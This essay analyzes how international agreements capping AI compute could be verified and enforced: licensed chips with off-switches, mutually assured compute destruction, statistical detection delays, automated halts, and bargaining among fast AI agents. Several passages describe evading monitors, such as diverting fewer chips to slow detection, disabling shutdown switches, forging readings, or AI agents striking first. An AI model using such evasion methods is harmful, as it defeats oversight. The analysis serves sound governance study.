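Treaties usually set review dates by the calendar. In their draft, Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years but acknowledge that this may be too slow. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile before month 19, so the first conference, at month 36, would come 17 months too late.

A better rule would trigger a review whenever estimated breakout time has fallen by a set fraction, such as a quarter. In Gan's example, that happens after about ten and a half months. Under a hardware freeze, with software improving at a tenth of the recent rate, it takes a little over three years. The frequency of reviews would therefore adjust to the cap, without anyone having to predict how often they were needed.

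The parties also need a way to lower the cap between reviews. In the draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A party that wanted to exploit a leak could withhold its approval. An AI agreement could instead borrow the principle behind the Iran deal's returning sanctions and keep an emergency cut in force until both countries agreed to undo it. They would then need to trust the official who could impose the cut.

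Exit terms raise a harder trade-off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a five-year term, a possible two-year extension and four months' notice of withdrawal. The notice period matches the fastest construction time for a large data center, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips. But rivals also need protection from the departure of a member that already has the chips, and four months plus a breakout of a few weeks would give them little time to respond. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. The country would then need longer to break out once it was free to do so. They recognize, given North Korea's withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty, that a country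 determined to leave would probably refuse.

A fixed end date has the same weakness as the expiry dates in the Iran deal, because companies can have their chips and plans ready for the day the cap lapses. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that restraint leads to a later burst of progress only if developers can quickly catch up to where they would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it. Raising the cap in steps avoids the sudden end. Each step should depend on a new estimate showing that the higher limit still leaves enough breakout time. If it doesn't, the cap should stay where it is, whatever date the treaty gives.

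## Can the response be made fast enough by preparing or automating it?

Governments could stop a violator's chips within hours if they built the means to do so before the agreement took effect. They would not need to assemble an army or win a Security Council vote. They would still have to establish that someone had cheated and then be willing to act, and both are hard to speed up.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

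The simplest prepared response is a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving new permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator issues each chip a license, a small file signed with the regulator's secret cryptographic key. The file contains the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the chip's identity, and a serial number that prevents reuse. The chip checks the signature, counts its own cycles, and halts when the allowance runs out.

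Licensing does not require a permanent internet connection, since people could carry new licenses to an isolated site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore describes it as a pause button that would still work after the chips had been sold and installed.

To stop a violator, the regulator only has to stop signing. This resembles the snapback sanctions in the Iran deal, which took effect unless the UN Security Council voted to prevent them. Delay by the regulator would therefore hurt the violator, whereas in most past cases it helped.

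A known violator can keep running for at most the length of one license. It gets that long if it renewed its licenses just before the others caught it. The table shows the latest point at which the others could catch a violator and still stop a breakout, for three of the takeoff speeds estimated earlier for a world with many more chips.

| License lasts | 15-day breakout | 3.7-day breakout | 14-hour breakout |
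|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Always too late | Always too late | Always too late |
| 7 days | Day 8 | Always too late | Always too late |
| 1 day | Day 14 | Day 2.7 | Always too late |
| 1 hour | An hour before the end | An hour before the end | Hour 13 |

Short licenses do better in the table, but they make lawful data centers more vulnerable to outages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licenses that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection by satellite or, if necessary, by physically delivering storage devices. However, each day added to a license also gives a violator another day to use the chips.

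Design details can weaken the limit further. The 2024 design would ideally let a chip store several licenses to avoid interruptions, but a chip with four weekly licenses stored could run for four weeks after the regulator stopped signing new ones. A proposal from the research organization RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it. A party with 50 million H100-equivalents would then still have the computing power of 500,000, as many as the secret project has in Plan A's scenario.

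The signing key would also become an extremely valuable secret. Anyone who stole it could license any chip indefinitely, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends encrypted backups in widely separated places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes licenses for AI agents, points out that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority. Someone would still have to judge whether an agreement had been broken, because the chip can only count its cycles.

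The technology for enforcing limits through the chips themselves is not ready. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) called research on hardware licensing "currently nascent" and said that engineers still had to work out how people might get around the limits on a chip's performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes off-switches built into chips as largely theoretical. The most detailed design it covers scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables an essential circuit when its authorization expires. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but that doesn't help against a violator that owns the data center.

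Estimates for the work run to a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in under two years, though most of the methods it reviewed would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that countries could verify rules on data centers within a few years with a serious effort. IFP, an American think tank, is still recommending the construction of test facilities and a first fully verifiable data center.

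American law is only starting to deal with locating chips, which is easier than turning them off. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of its annual defense bill, would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version of the bill examined in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

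Until better hardware exists, inspectors could shut down AI chips by cutting a site's power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that outsiders can confirm a shutdown from the site's power use, and perhaps from its heat. Cutting the power would also stop any hospital or bank systems in the same building, so the parties would have to house AI chips separately.

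### Putting each side's data centers within the other's reach

A country won't shut down its own chips just because a rival accuses it of cheating, so Plan A lets the rival shut them down. Under mutually assured compute destruction, as Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China's data centers would be in Canada and need messages from the United States. A government that detected a violation would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centers.

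Putting data centers in third countries is strange but deliberate. Sending missiles into a rival's homeland could start a nuclear war, while a data center in a third country is a less provocative target and harder for its owner to defend. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target. thezvi replies that this isn't one of the plan's harder problems if Canada is paid enough.

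Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on "dry tinder" raises three objections to the scheme. First, detection may be too slow if it takes even a few days, because a violator may have finished its takeoff by then. Second, a violator that hasn't finished could copy its best models and algorithms to a safe place just before it loses its chips, and start the race to rebuild with a large lead. Third, a violator could set millions of expert-level AIs to finding weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse such work, but the people who maintain the equipment need to search for the same weaknesses.

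He then asks whether a rival could destroy the violator's data centers quickly enough. The violator might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, and it could disrupt the rival's forces while flying in troops to defend the data centers. Keeping each country's military well away from its own data centers would help. But choosing where to put the data centers gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within China's reach and others within America's, so neither China nor America could stop Europe by itself. China and Europe could also break out together.

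Davidson worries most that nobody would give the order to destroy, even if everything worked. Surviving chip plants and robots could soon replace destroyed data centers, so Plan A would confine the plants and robots to zones that the rival could also destroy. By the late 2030s, they might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips. Companies facing the destruction of nearly everything they owned would lobby much harder.

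Plan A's main answer to the tinder problem, which Davidson raised when he read a draft, is mutually assured compute destruction. It says less about how governments would decide to use it. One critic complained that Plan A describes in detail how each country could cripple the other but has no procedure for settling a dispute short of that, and asked whether the plan was to have regular Cuban missile crises. A co-author at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The co-author thought that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone devised one.

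That is a fair defense of signing the agreement, but it doesn't resolve the objection about speed. Improvising a response takes time, and the time available shrinks each year as the stock of chips under the plan grows.

### Destroy or race?

Suppose that China discovers an American violation. If it carries out its threat to destroy American data centers, the United States will destroy Chinese ones in return. If it doesn't, both countries keep their data centers and race. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Davidson points out that here the same fear would stop China from enforcing the agreement.

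The comparison with nuclear retaliation slightly understates the case for Plan A, because destroying a violator's chips might prevent a catastrophe, whereas a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains only revenge by retaliating. But the compliant side has to believe in that catastrophe strongly enough to accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

A simple calculation shows how strongly. Let a future in which the compliant side keeps its economy be worth 1 to it, and a catastrophe 0. Let c be the share of that value which it loses by carrying out the response, d the chance of catastrophe that remains afterward, and r the chance of catastrophe in a race. Responding is better if

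(1 − d)(1 − c) > 1 − r.

The next table assumes that d is 10 percent. The costs are only illustrations.

| Response | Share of value lost | Responding is better if a race is riskier than |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chips for a few days | Almost none | About 10% |
| Destroy the data centers | 20% | 28% |
| Destroy the data centers, chip plants and robots | 70% | 73% |

A president who thinks a race has a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster would destroy data centers but not the rest of the economy. The surviving plants and robots could then rebuild them, so the threat would fail where Plan A most depends on it. Beliefs about the risk may also change during an agreement meant to last more than a decade.

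Relative computing power complicates the choice. Plan A lets each country keep some chips in cold storage, out of its rival's reach, in roughly the proportions that held before the deal. In 2040 the United States would have 1.75 times China's total computing power, but ten times as much in storage. Under the plan's assumptions, a country with ten times the computing power moves five times as fast. The United States would therefore move about 1.5 times as fast as China in a race that began with all their chips, but five times as fast if both had only their stored chips. China would fall further behind if it punished a US violation by reducing both countries to their stored chips.

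The United States has the opposite incentive. Destroying both sides' data centers would restore its old lead, so an American threat to respond is more believable than a Chinese one. It is also more dangerous, because an American government might be tempted to announce a violation that hadn't happened. The critic of Plan A saw a similar danger from China, which might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips and could better survive losing them. Equal shares in cold storage would reduce this American incentive, but the United States would have to give up most of its advantage in advance.

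### Sabotage without an agreement

Countries could also threaten each other's AI projects without signing anything. In the best-known case for this, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to bombing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

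Unlike Plan A's scheme, MAIM doesn't require anyone to move data centers or install licensed chips, so the threat could apply now. But without inspectors, a rival would have to detect a dangerous project by spying, which is probably slower than inspection. Without an agreed cap, it would also have to decide for itself what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on a ladder of escalation, placing data centers away from cities and being more open about their projects. Those measures would move MAIM some way toward a treaty.

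In September 2026, a former Obama administration official urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centers and to start preparing drills (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Others are skeptical, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Critics mostly doubt that a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over research that had not yet hurt anyone.

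Even if bombing were fast enough, its effect might not last. As a rough guide, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a country's stock is growing at that rate and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves the chip plants alone, new production would restore the stock to its earlier size in about seven months.

One quantitative model of strikes on the United States and China supports a similar conclusion. In the model, destroying chips alone hardly delays superintelligence if the victim keeps building. Destroying the chip plants can cause almost ten times the delay, but this works best early, before there is much evidence that anyone's AI is dangerous. In the last year before superintelligence, no combination of strikes delayed it by more than three years, even when the attacker kept destroying new data centers as they opened. The attacker would have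 to hit several dozen sites, and the victim could recover much of its lost time by giving its surviving chips to its leading company.

Three years is much longer than any response window discussed so far, so strikes could stop an immediate breakout. But they could not hold a determined country back indefinitely, and by then the two sides would probably be at war. Strikes are therefore a poor substitute for stopping chips remotely, and a last resort if the remote shutdown fails.

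### How long does it take to be sure?

All these responses begin with a judgment that someone has cheated. Inspectors who raise an alarm at the first odd reading will often be wrong, but waiting for certainty may leave too little time to respond. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, originally to help factories quickly detect when a machine began making faulty parts.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score. For each new reading, the inspector compares how likely it would be if something had gone wrong with how likely it would be if nothing had. The logarithm of that ratio is the evidence in the reading:

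new score = the larger of 0 and [old score + ln(probability if cheating / probability if honest)].

While a site is honest, the evidence is negative on average and the score stays near zero. Once the site starts cheating, the score climbs, and the inspector raises the alarm when it passes a threshold. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms have to be rare, no other method can do much better in the worst case. The average delay is roughly

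delay = ln(average time between false alarms) / (average evidence per reading),

with time measured in readings.

Suppose inspectors take a reading every hour, and a reading from a cheating site carries 0.05 units of evidence on average. One false alarm a year is one in 8,760 readings, and ln(8,760) is about 9.1. The delay is therefore about 9.1/0.05 = 182 hours, or 7.6 days. The table also shows the delay if each reading carries 0.47 units.

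| Average time between false alarms | Delay at 0.05 units an hour | Delay at 0.47 units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.5 days | 14 hours |
| 1 year | 7.6 days | 19 hours |
| 10 years | 9.5 days | 24 hours |
| 1,000 years | 13.3 days | 34 hours |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth adds about two days to the detection delay at the weaker level of evidence and only five hours at the stronger one. Better evidence shortens the delay much more than allowing more false alarms does. To find a violation within a day while keeping false alarms to one in ten years, inspectors need about 0.47 units of evidence an hour, more than nine times what they had in the example.

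To illustrate these units, suppose a data center's hourly power draw varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve. A violation that shifts the average by a third of the standard deviation (the usual size of the variation) provides about 0.05 units an hour. One that shifts it by almost a full standard deviation provides 0.47. Evidence from independent instruments adds up, so ten weak instruments could replace one strong one, but not if they share a flaw or the violator has tampered with them in the same way.

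A violator can exploit this arithmetic by diverting fewer chips. If it diverts half as many, the shift in power draw is half as large, but evidence builds up only a quarter as fast, so detection takes four times as long. Its research slows down much less. By Plan A's rule, a takeoff with half the chips takes about 1.6 times as long. Suppose a violator using all its chips would need 15 days to break out, and inspectors would catch it after 9.5. With half its chips, it would need 24 days, but inspectors would need 38. Inspectors should therefore test their methods against violators that divert only some of their chips, as well as those that divert all of them.

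Monitoring more sites means either more false alarms or a longer wait. If inspectors watch 1,000 data centers separately and each produces one false alarm every ten years, they will get about two a week in total. To limit the whole system to one every ten years, they would have to wait almost six days longer at the weaker level of evidence, or 15 hours longer at the stronger one.

An average of one false alarm every ten years is far too many if the response is to bomb data centers, because an agreement that lasted a decade would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. Lowering that chance to about 1 percent requires the thousand-year standard in the last row, and finding a violation within a day at that standard takes about 0.67 units an hour.

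### What real false alarms look like

The formula covers only false alarms that arise by chance, when a run of innocent readings happens to look suspicious. The false alarms that have come closest to starting nuclear wars had other causes.

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers established within minutes that satellites and radars had detected no missiles, but fighter jets had already taken off. The following June, a faulty computer chip twice produced reports of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines.

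On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

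Nobody could have estimated the frequency of these errors from the normal variation in the readings. A training tape looks exactly like an attack by design. An official who reads that an AI monitoring system will make one mistake in a thousand years should ask whether that estimate accounts for errors such as a mislabeled test file.

In each case people avoided disaster partly by checking a second kind of instrument. This check works well for missiles because they are either on the radar or not. Plan A's critic notes that an AI takeoff has no equally clear signal, and compares it to a missile launch whose only sign is a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing. A government might have an odd pattern of power use and an informant's report, but no quick way to determine what they meant.

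### Should a machine trigger the response?

Davidson suggests that as computing power accumulates, governments should let very reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. This would address the objection that worries him most, because a violator could no longer hope that a new president would hesitate or that companies would talk the government out of bombing.

Preparing or automating the response could make deterrence much stronger. In the earlier example based on Iklé's argument, if a response always followed detection, the penalty needed to deter a violation would fall from two and a half times the violator's gain to about 5 percent of that gain.

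How much automating the response helps depends on how long a breakout takes. Suppose that detection takes a day and licenses last a day. In a 15-day breakout, governments would have 13 days to decide and would not need automation. Kennedy took only six days to choose and announce a blockade of Cuba. If the evidence were weaker and detection took 9.5 days, they would have four and a half days, which would be uncomfortable but might be enough with a plan agreed in advance. A 3.7-day breakout would leave 1.7 days even if detection took only one. A 14-hour breakout would leave people almost no time to take part, and an automated response would also fail without much better instruments. Those instruments would have to supply 1.9 units of evidence an hour to detect the violation within six hours at one false alarm in ten years.

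The case for automation is therefore strongest in the late years of a plan that lets chips accumulate, which is also when a mistake would destroy the most. A mistaken strike on data centers could wipe out years of investment and everything that depended on the chips, and the other country, having done nothing to provoke it, might take it for the start of a war. If both countries had automatic systems, the system in the country that was hit could classify the strike as a violation and respond within minutes.

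Deliberate deception is a worse danger than error. A third country, a terrorist group, or a faction opposed to the agreement could make both countries lose their computing power just by making one of them appear to cheat. Page's method doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that honest readings vary at random, and a forger can produce whatever readings the system treats as conclusive. A human official might ask who would benefit, as Petrov asked why anyone would attack with five missiles.

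Governments have been wary of removing the final human check. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order nuclear retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts it still left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bombing a data center in Mongolia is much less serious than using nuclear weapons, but the US and Chinese governments would probably want a person involved for the same reasons.

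### Stop first, destroy later

A machine could more safely trigger a response that people can undo. American stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 percent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified, because an unnecessary halt does little harm.

Continue messages allow the same approach. The chips stop when the messages stop, and they can restart within hours if the alarm was false. If replacing destroyed chips takes a year, one mistaken strike loses as much computing time as about 120 mistaken three-day halts. The parties could therefore accept a much lower standard of proof for a halt. The next table sketches such a ladder, using the stronger level of evidence from the earlier example.

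| Step | Who decides | Acceptable rate of false alarms | Average delay | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop research jobs at one site | Machine | One a month | 14 hours | Minutes |
| Stop every AI chip at the site | Machine | One a year | 19 hours | Hours |
| Stop all of the suspect's AI chips | Governments, or a machine if breakout takes only days | One in ten years | 24 hours | Hours to days |
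| Destroy the chips | Governments | One in a thousand years | 34 hours | A year or more |

In a 3.7-day breakout, the second step would begin with almost three days left. Inspectors could then enter the building, copy the chips' memory and compare it with what the owner had declared. Governments would no longer have to rely only on readings from outside, and they could decide about destruction while the chips were stopped. But if licenses lasted a day, some chips might run for another day before stopping, so this sequence of steps needs shorter licenses or a direct way to cut the power.

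A bipartisan bill introduced in the United States in 2026 would similarly let the Department of Homeland Security order a domestic company to slow down or shut off a dangerous AI model, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. It wouldn't bind a foreign government, but a country that had used such powers on its own companies would at least know how long a shutdown takes.

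Automatic halts can backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7 percent. The rule closed them twice in four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the limit was reached, and regulators suspended it that week. A country that expected a halt might likewise rush to finish forbidden work or move its best models to hidden chips.

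A rival could also abuse the halt by raising false alarms to disrupt the other side's economy. The agreement could discourage this by stopping the accuser's chips for the same length of time. Every alarm would then disrupt the accuser's economy too, though less so if the accuser depended less on AI. A halt would also be a weaker threat than destruction, since a violator expecting only a few days' interruption might think cheating was worth a try. Destruction would have to remain possible for anyone who refused to let inspectors in or whose chips kept running.

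Regular tests would show whether the chips stop when they should. Each side could withhold messages from a few hundred randomly chosen chips every month and check that they shut down. If 1 percent of a country's chips had a disabled switch, a test of 300 would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Tests would also give engineers practice in restarting chips after a false alarm. The tests would not catch a switch that a skilled saboteur had altered to work normally until the breakout, so inspectors would also have to take some chips apart.

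## What changes if both sides are fast AI agents?

A breakout that takes a week is not necessarily too fast to stop. A week is a short time for a parliament, but an AI agent that thinks fifty times as fast as a person could fit almost a year of deliberation into it. If agents ran both sides and did everything fifty times as fast, breakout, detection and response times would all shrink in the same proportion, so the compliant parties could still stop any violation they could have stopped before. But some steps will not speed up, and the outcome depends on which side has more of them.

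### What speeds up and what stays slow

Analysis, planning and negotiation can speed up the most. Agents could read every monitoring log at once, check it against what the owner declared, and compare conclusions with other governments' agents within minutes. But they could not make concrete set or ships sail fifty times as fast. They would also have to wait for evidence, because a power meter produces readings at the same rate however fast agents analyze them. Where a law or treaty requires people to consent, agents would have to wait for those people to decide.

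The next table uses invented figures to show what happens when only the thinking becomes fifty times as fast.

| Step | People on both sides | Agents on both sides | Agents, with a remote shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator's research and planning | 10 months | 6 days | 6 days |
| Violator's construction and experiments | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Breakout time | 12 months | 2.2 months | 2.2 months |
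| Collecting evidence | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Analyzing it | 2 months | 1 day | 1 day |
| Deciding | 4 months | 2 days | 2 days |
| Carrying out the response | 2 months | 2 months | 1 day |
| Detection and response time | 9 months | 3.1 months | 1.2 months |

The compliant parties have three months to spare when both sides are people, but are almost a month too late when both sides are agents. Both sides' agents think equally fast, but the compliant parties have three months of slow steps and the violator has only two. A remote shutdown would give the compliant parties a month to spare. But if people have to approve the shutdown, they must do it within about five weeks, compared with the four months they took before.

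A violator that already had its chips and only needed better software might have hardly any slow steps. The compliant parties would then have to cut almost all of their own slow steps, including most of the month they spend collecting evidence.

Faster thinking also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. The Reagan administration argued for years about the Krasnoyarsk radar, partly because its departments wanted different things. Agents that faithfully represented those departments might reach the same deadlock within hours.

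### The lead that remains

If the compliant side can't shut the violator down, it can still abandon the cap and start growing too. Suppose it resumes after a total delay r, and both sides then double their stocks every t. The violator's lead stops widening and settles at

settled lead = 2^(r/t).

The table gives the result for a delay of one week, and the longest delay that would keep the lead below 1.5 to 1.

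| Doubling time | Settled lead after a one-week delay | Longest delay for a lead below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 | 4 days |
| 1 month | 1.17 | 18 days |
| 6 months | 1.03 | 3.5 months |

A week's delay hardly matters if stocks double every six months, but if they double every week, it leaves the violator with twice its rival's stock for as long as both keep growing. In every row, the rival has what the violator had a week earlier, but that week gives the violator a larger advantage if growth speeds up. If both sides doubled monthly at first and weekly later, the violator's stock would go from 1.17 times its rival's to twice its rival's, even though the rival had responded just as quickly.

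Whether a fixed lead is decisive depends on how easily the larger side can turn it into a victory. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. In that model, an attacker with twice as many equally good machines destroys its opponent and loses only 13 percent of its own. With 17 percent more machines than its opponent, it loses about half, and with 3 percent more, it loses over three-quarters. Real battles follow the model only loosely, but it suggests why a 3 percent lead would not be frightening in the way a two-to-one lead would.

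A strong defense can cancel the attacker's lead. In Lanchester's model, an attacker with twice as many machines loses if each defending machine is more than four times as effective as an attacking one. If the attacker has 1.17 times as many, defending machines need to be only about 1.4 times as effective. Secure nuclear weapons would protect a country against much larger leads, at least from conquest.

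Limits to growth also shrink the lead, because the violator reaches them first. Suppose each side can grow to 100 times its original stock on its own territory, and growth slows smoothly as it approaches that ceiling. If stocks initially double every week, a violator with a one-week head start is still about 1.8 times as large as its rival after five weeks, but only 1.4 times after seven and 1.1 times after ten. This protects the rival only if it survives those ten weeks and each side has its own resources. If both draw on a common supply that belongs to whoever claims it first, a violator that stays twice its rival's size as both grow takes two-thirds of the supply and keeps it.

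### Can the ability to rebuild deter a violation?

Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about a similar situation, in which everyone has disarmed but anyone can rearm. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea that rearmament could deter cheating back to 1946. That year the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed putting atomic plants in several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs.

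The journalist Jonathan Schell developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. He argued that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and that this knowledge could keep the peace after the weapons were gone. A country that rearmed would soon face rearmed opponents and gain nothing, so "factory would deter factory." Schell wanted the agreement to let countries stay at a defined level of readiness to rearm, and he wanted them to have defenses that could blunt the small, untested force a cheater might build in secret.

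A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books in October 1984 summarized Schell's proposal as rearming in about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that a country that had got rid of everything couldn't rearm that fast. Schell later put less weight on rebuilding. In *Reaching Zero*, a 2010 essay in The Nation, he wrote that the threatened countries' conventional forces would surely be enough. But he had conceded in *The Power of Abolition* that if a country like Russia cheated, others could stop it only by returning to nuclear arms.

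The economist Thomas Schelling thought that the same ability to rebuild would make a disarmed world more dangerous. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) proposed describing each country by a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two, but India might now need only a few weeks. In a crisis, every government would expect the others to start building and would rush to rearm first. The winner could then bomb its rivals' factories or demand that they surrender. Countries would therefore keep plans ready to start rebuilding immediately and have targets prepared for a first strike.

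Bollfrass replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) that Schelling overestimated what a handful of bombs can do. He argued that destroying cities has never won a war, and that powers that had agreed to disarm would also have prepared a swift conventional response. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted Schell's mechanism because only finished weapons deter, not factories. According to Ford, Waltz also pointed out that an aggressor could seize some territory before its victim rearmed, then dare the victim to fight a nuclear war to get it back.

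For AI, much depends on whether the first gains from cheating give a small advantage, as extra factories would, or a decisive one, as the first bomb might. A violator with 10 percent more robots than its rival can't dictate terms, so Schell's argument works reasonably well for a cap on robots or factories. But a side that finished a software takeoff a week before its rivals might be able to disable their computers, which is close to what Schelling feared.

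### Reserves under a cap

An agreement could let each party hold idle chips or factories in reserve, to switch on if another party cheats, which seems to follow Schell's advice. But the violator could switch on its own reserve first. Suppose each reserve would quadruple its owner's working stock, and both the doubling time and the delay are one week.

| Arrangement | Violator's lead just before the rival responds | Settled lead |
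|---|---|---|
| No reserves | 2 | 2 |
| Each side controls its own reserve | 8 | 2 |
| Each side can open its reserve only if the other cheats | 2 | 0.5 |

If each side controls its own reserves, the settled lead stays the same but the violator's temporary lead becomes four times as large, which is a small-scale version of Schelling's race. If the reserves are locked, the compliant side ends up with twice the violator's stock, which achieves what Schell wanted.

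Other parties could hold the keys to a locked reserve, as with the "continue" messages that keep chips running. They would still have to decide quickly who had cheated, and a party could fake evidence to get its own reserve unlocked.

The reserve would also have to survive an attack. Schell insisted on this for nuclear rearmament, and Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested putting the necessary equipment in deep tunnels. Ford objects that a country would have to protect the whole chain of factories, materials, missiles and communications, because an attacker could disable the chain by breaking any one link. Chips in a bunker are useless without power, cooling, and staff or robots to connect them. A reserve that is already installed and powered is quicker to start but easier for its owner to misuse.

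### Would agents with limited goals be easier to deter?

An agent with limited goals, such as running one port well, has little use for a million extra chips. In Gan's main example, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 and a joint pause is worth 2.5. If a breakout were worth only 2.6 to an agent with limited goals, deterring the agent would take about a sixth as much monitoring. If a breakout were worth less than the pause, no monitoring would be needed.

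However, such light monitoring would rarely stop a violation. At one-sixth of the original rate, an agent that cheated would succeed 94 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in the main example. The agreement would depend almost entirely on the agent really having those goals, which other parties can't inspect directly. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that even governments content with the status quo cannot bind their successors. Similarly, an agent's owner could retrain or replace it overnight.

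Satisfied parties may also attack out of fear. Jervis, a political scientist, illustrates this with a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they trap the stag and everyone eats well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave has a reason to leave first.

Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to an agent, breaking out first is worth f, and being the victim of a breakout is worth s. If the agent thinks the other side will break out with probability q, it does better to wait only if

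q < (1 − f)/(1 − s).

Let f be 0.9, so that the agent would rather keep the agreement than break out. If the victim of a breakout loses everything, s is 0, and the agent will strike first if it thinks the chance that the other side will break out is just over 10 percent. If the victim keeps most of what it values, so that s is 0.8, the agent can wait until it thinks that chance is 50 percent. Limited goals help only if the agent can also expect to survive someone else's breakout.

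Jervis makes the same point with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had powerful neighbors and might have been in grave danger if it waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs. Jervis argues that such fears can be eased by inspections, strong defenses, and replacing one large exchange with many small ones. For AI agents, that could mean raising a cap in small steps, so that no single betrayal is fatal.

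### Striking before the window closes

Fear is strongest when a party expects to be less able to defend itself later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this expectation can cause war even if neither side misunderstands the other. Two countries could usually both do better by dividing what they are fighting over, since war destroys some of it. But a country that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to honor today's bargain later, so its rival may attack before the balance of power shifts.

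In Powell's basic example, patient states go to war if the fall in the declining side's chance of winning is greater than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. Such a fall never makes it worth starting a war that destroys half the prize, because it would have to be more than 100 percentage points. If war destroys 10 percent, a fall of just over 11 points is enough. If one side can switch off the other's chips with a cyberattack that destroys only 2 percent, a fall of just over 2 points is enough. Powell finds that an advantage in striking first has a similar effect, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

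Cleaner ways of stopping a violator, such as a remote shutdown, therefore make enforcement easier. But a party that could use them without proof of a violation would be more tempted to strike first.

If chips accumulate under an agreement, a party that could stop a breakout by its rival this year may expect one next year to be too fast to stop. The rival may have no plan to break out, but it can't prove that it never will.

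Fast agents may have one advantage, which is that they can bargain more often. Powell's condition compares how much power shifts between rounds of bargaining with what the parties save by avoiding war. Suppose a rival's chance of winning will rise by 30 points over a month, and war would destroy 10 percent of the prize. Governments that can bargain only once a month face the whole shift at once, and the declining side attacks. Agents that bargain daily face about one point at a time, which is small enough to settle peacefully. But they also have to deliver and verify their concessions every day, which is feasible for money or access to data but not for moving a factory.

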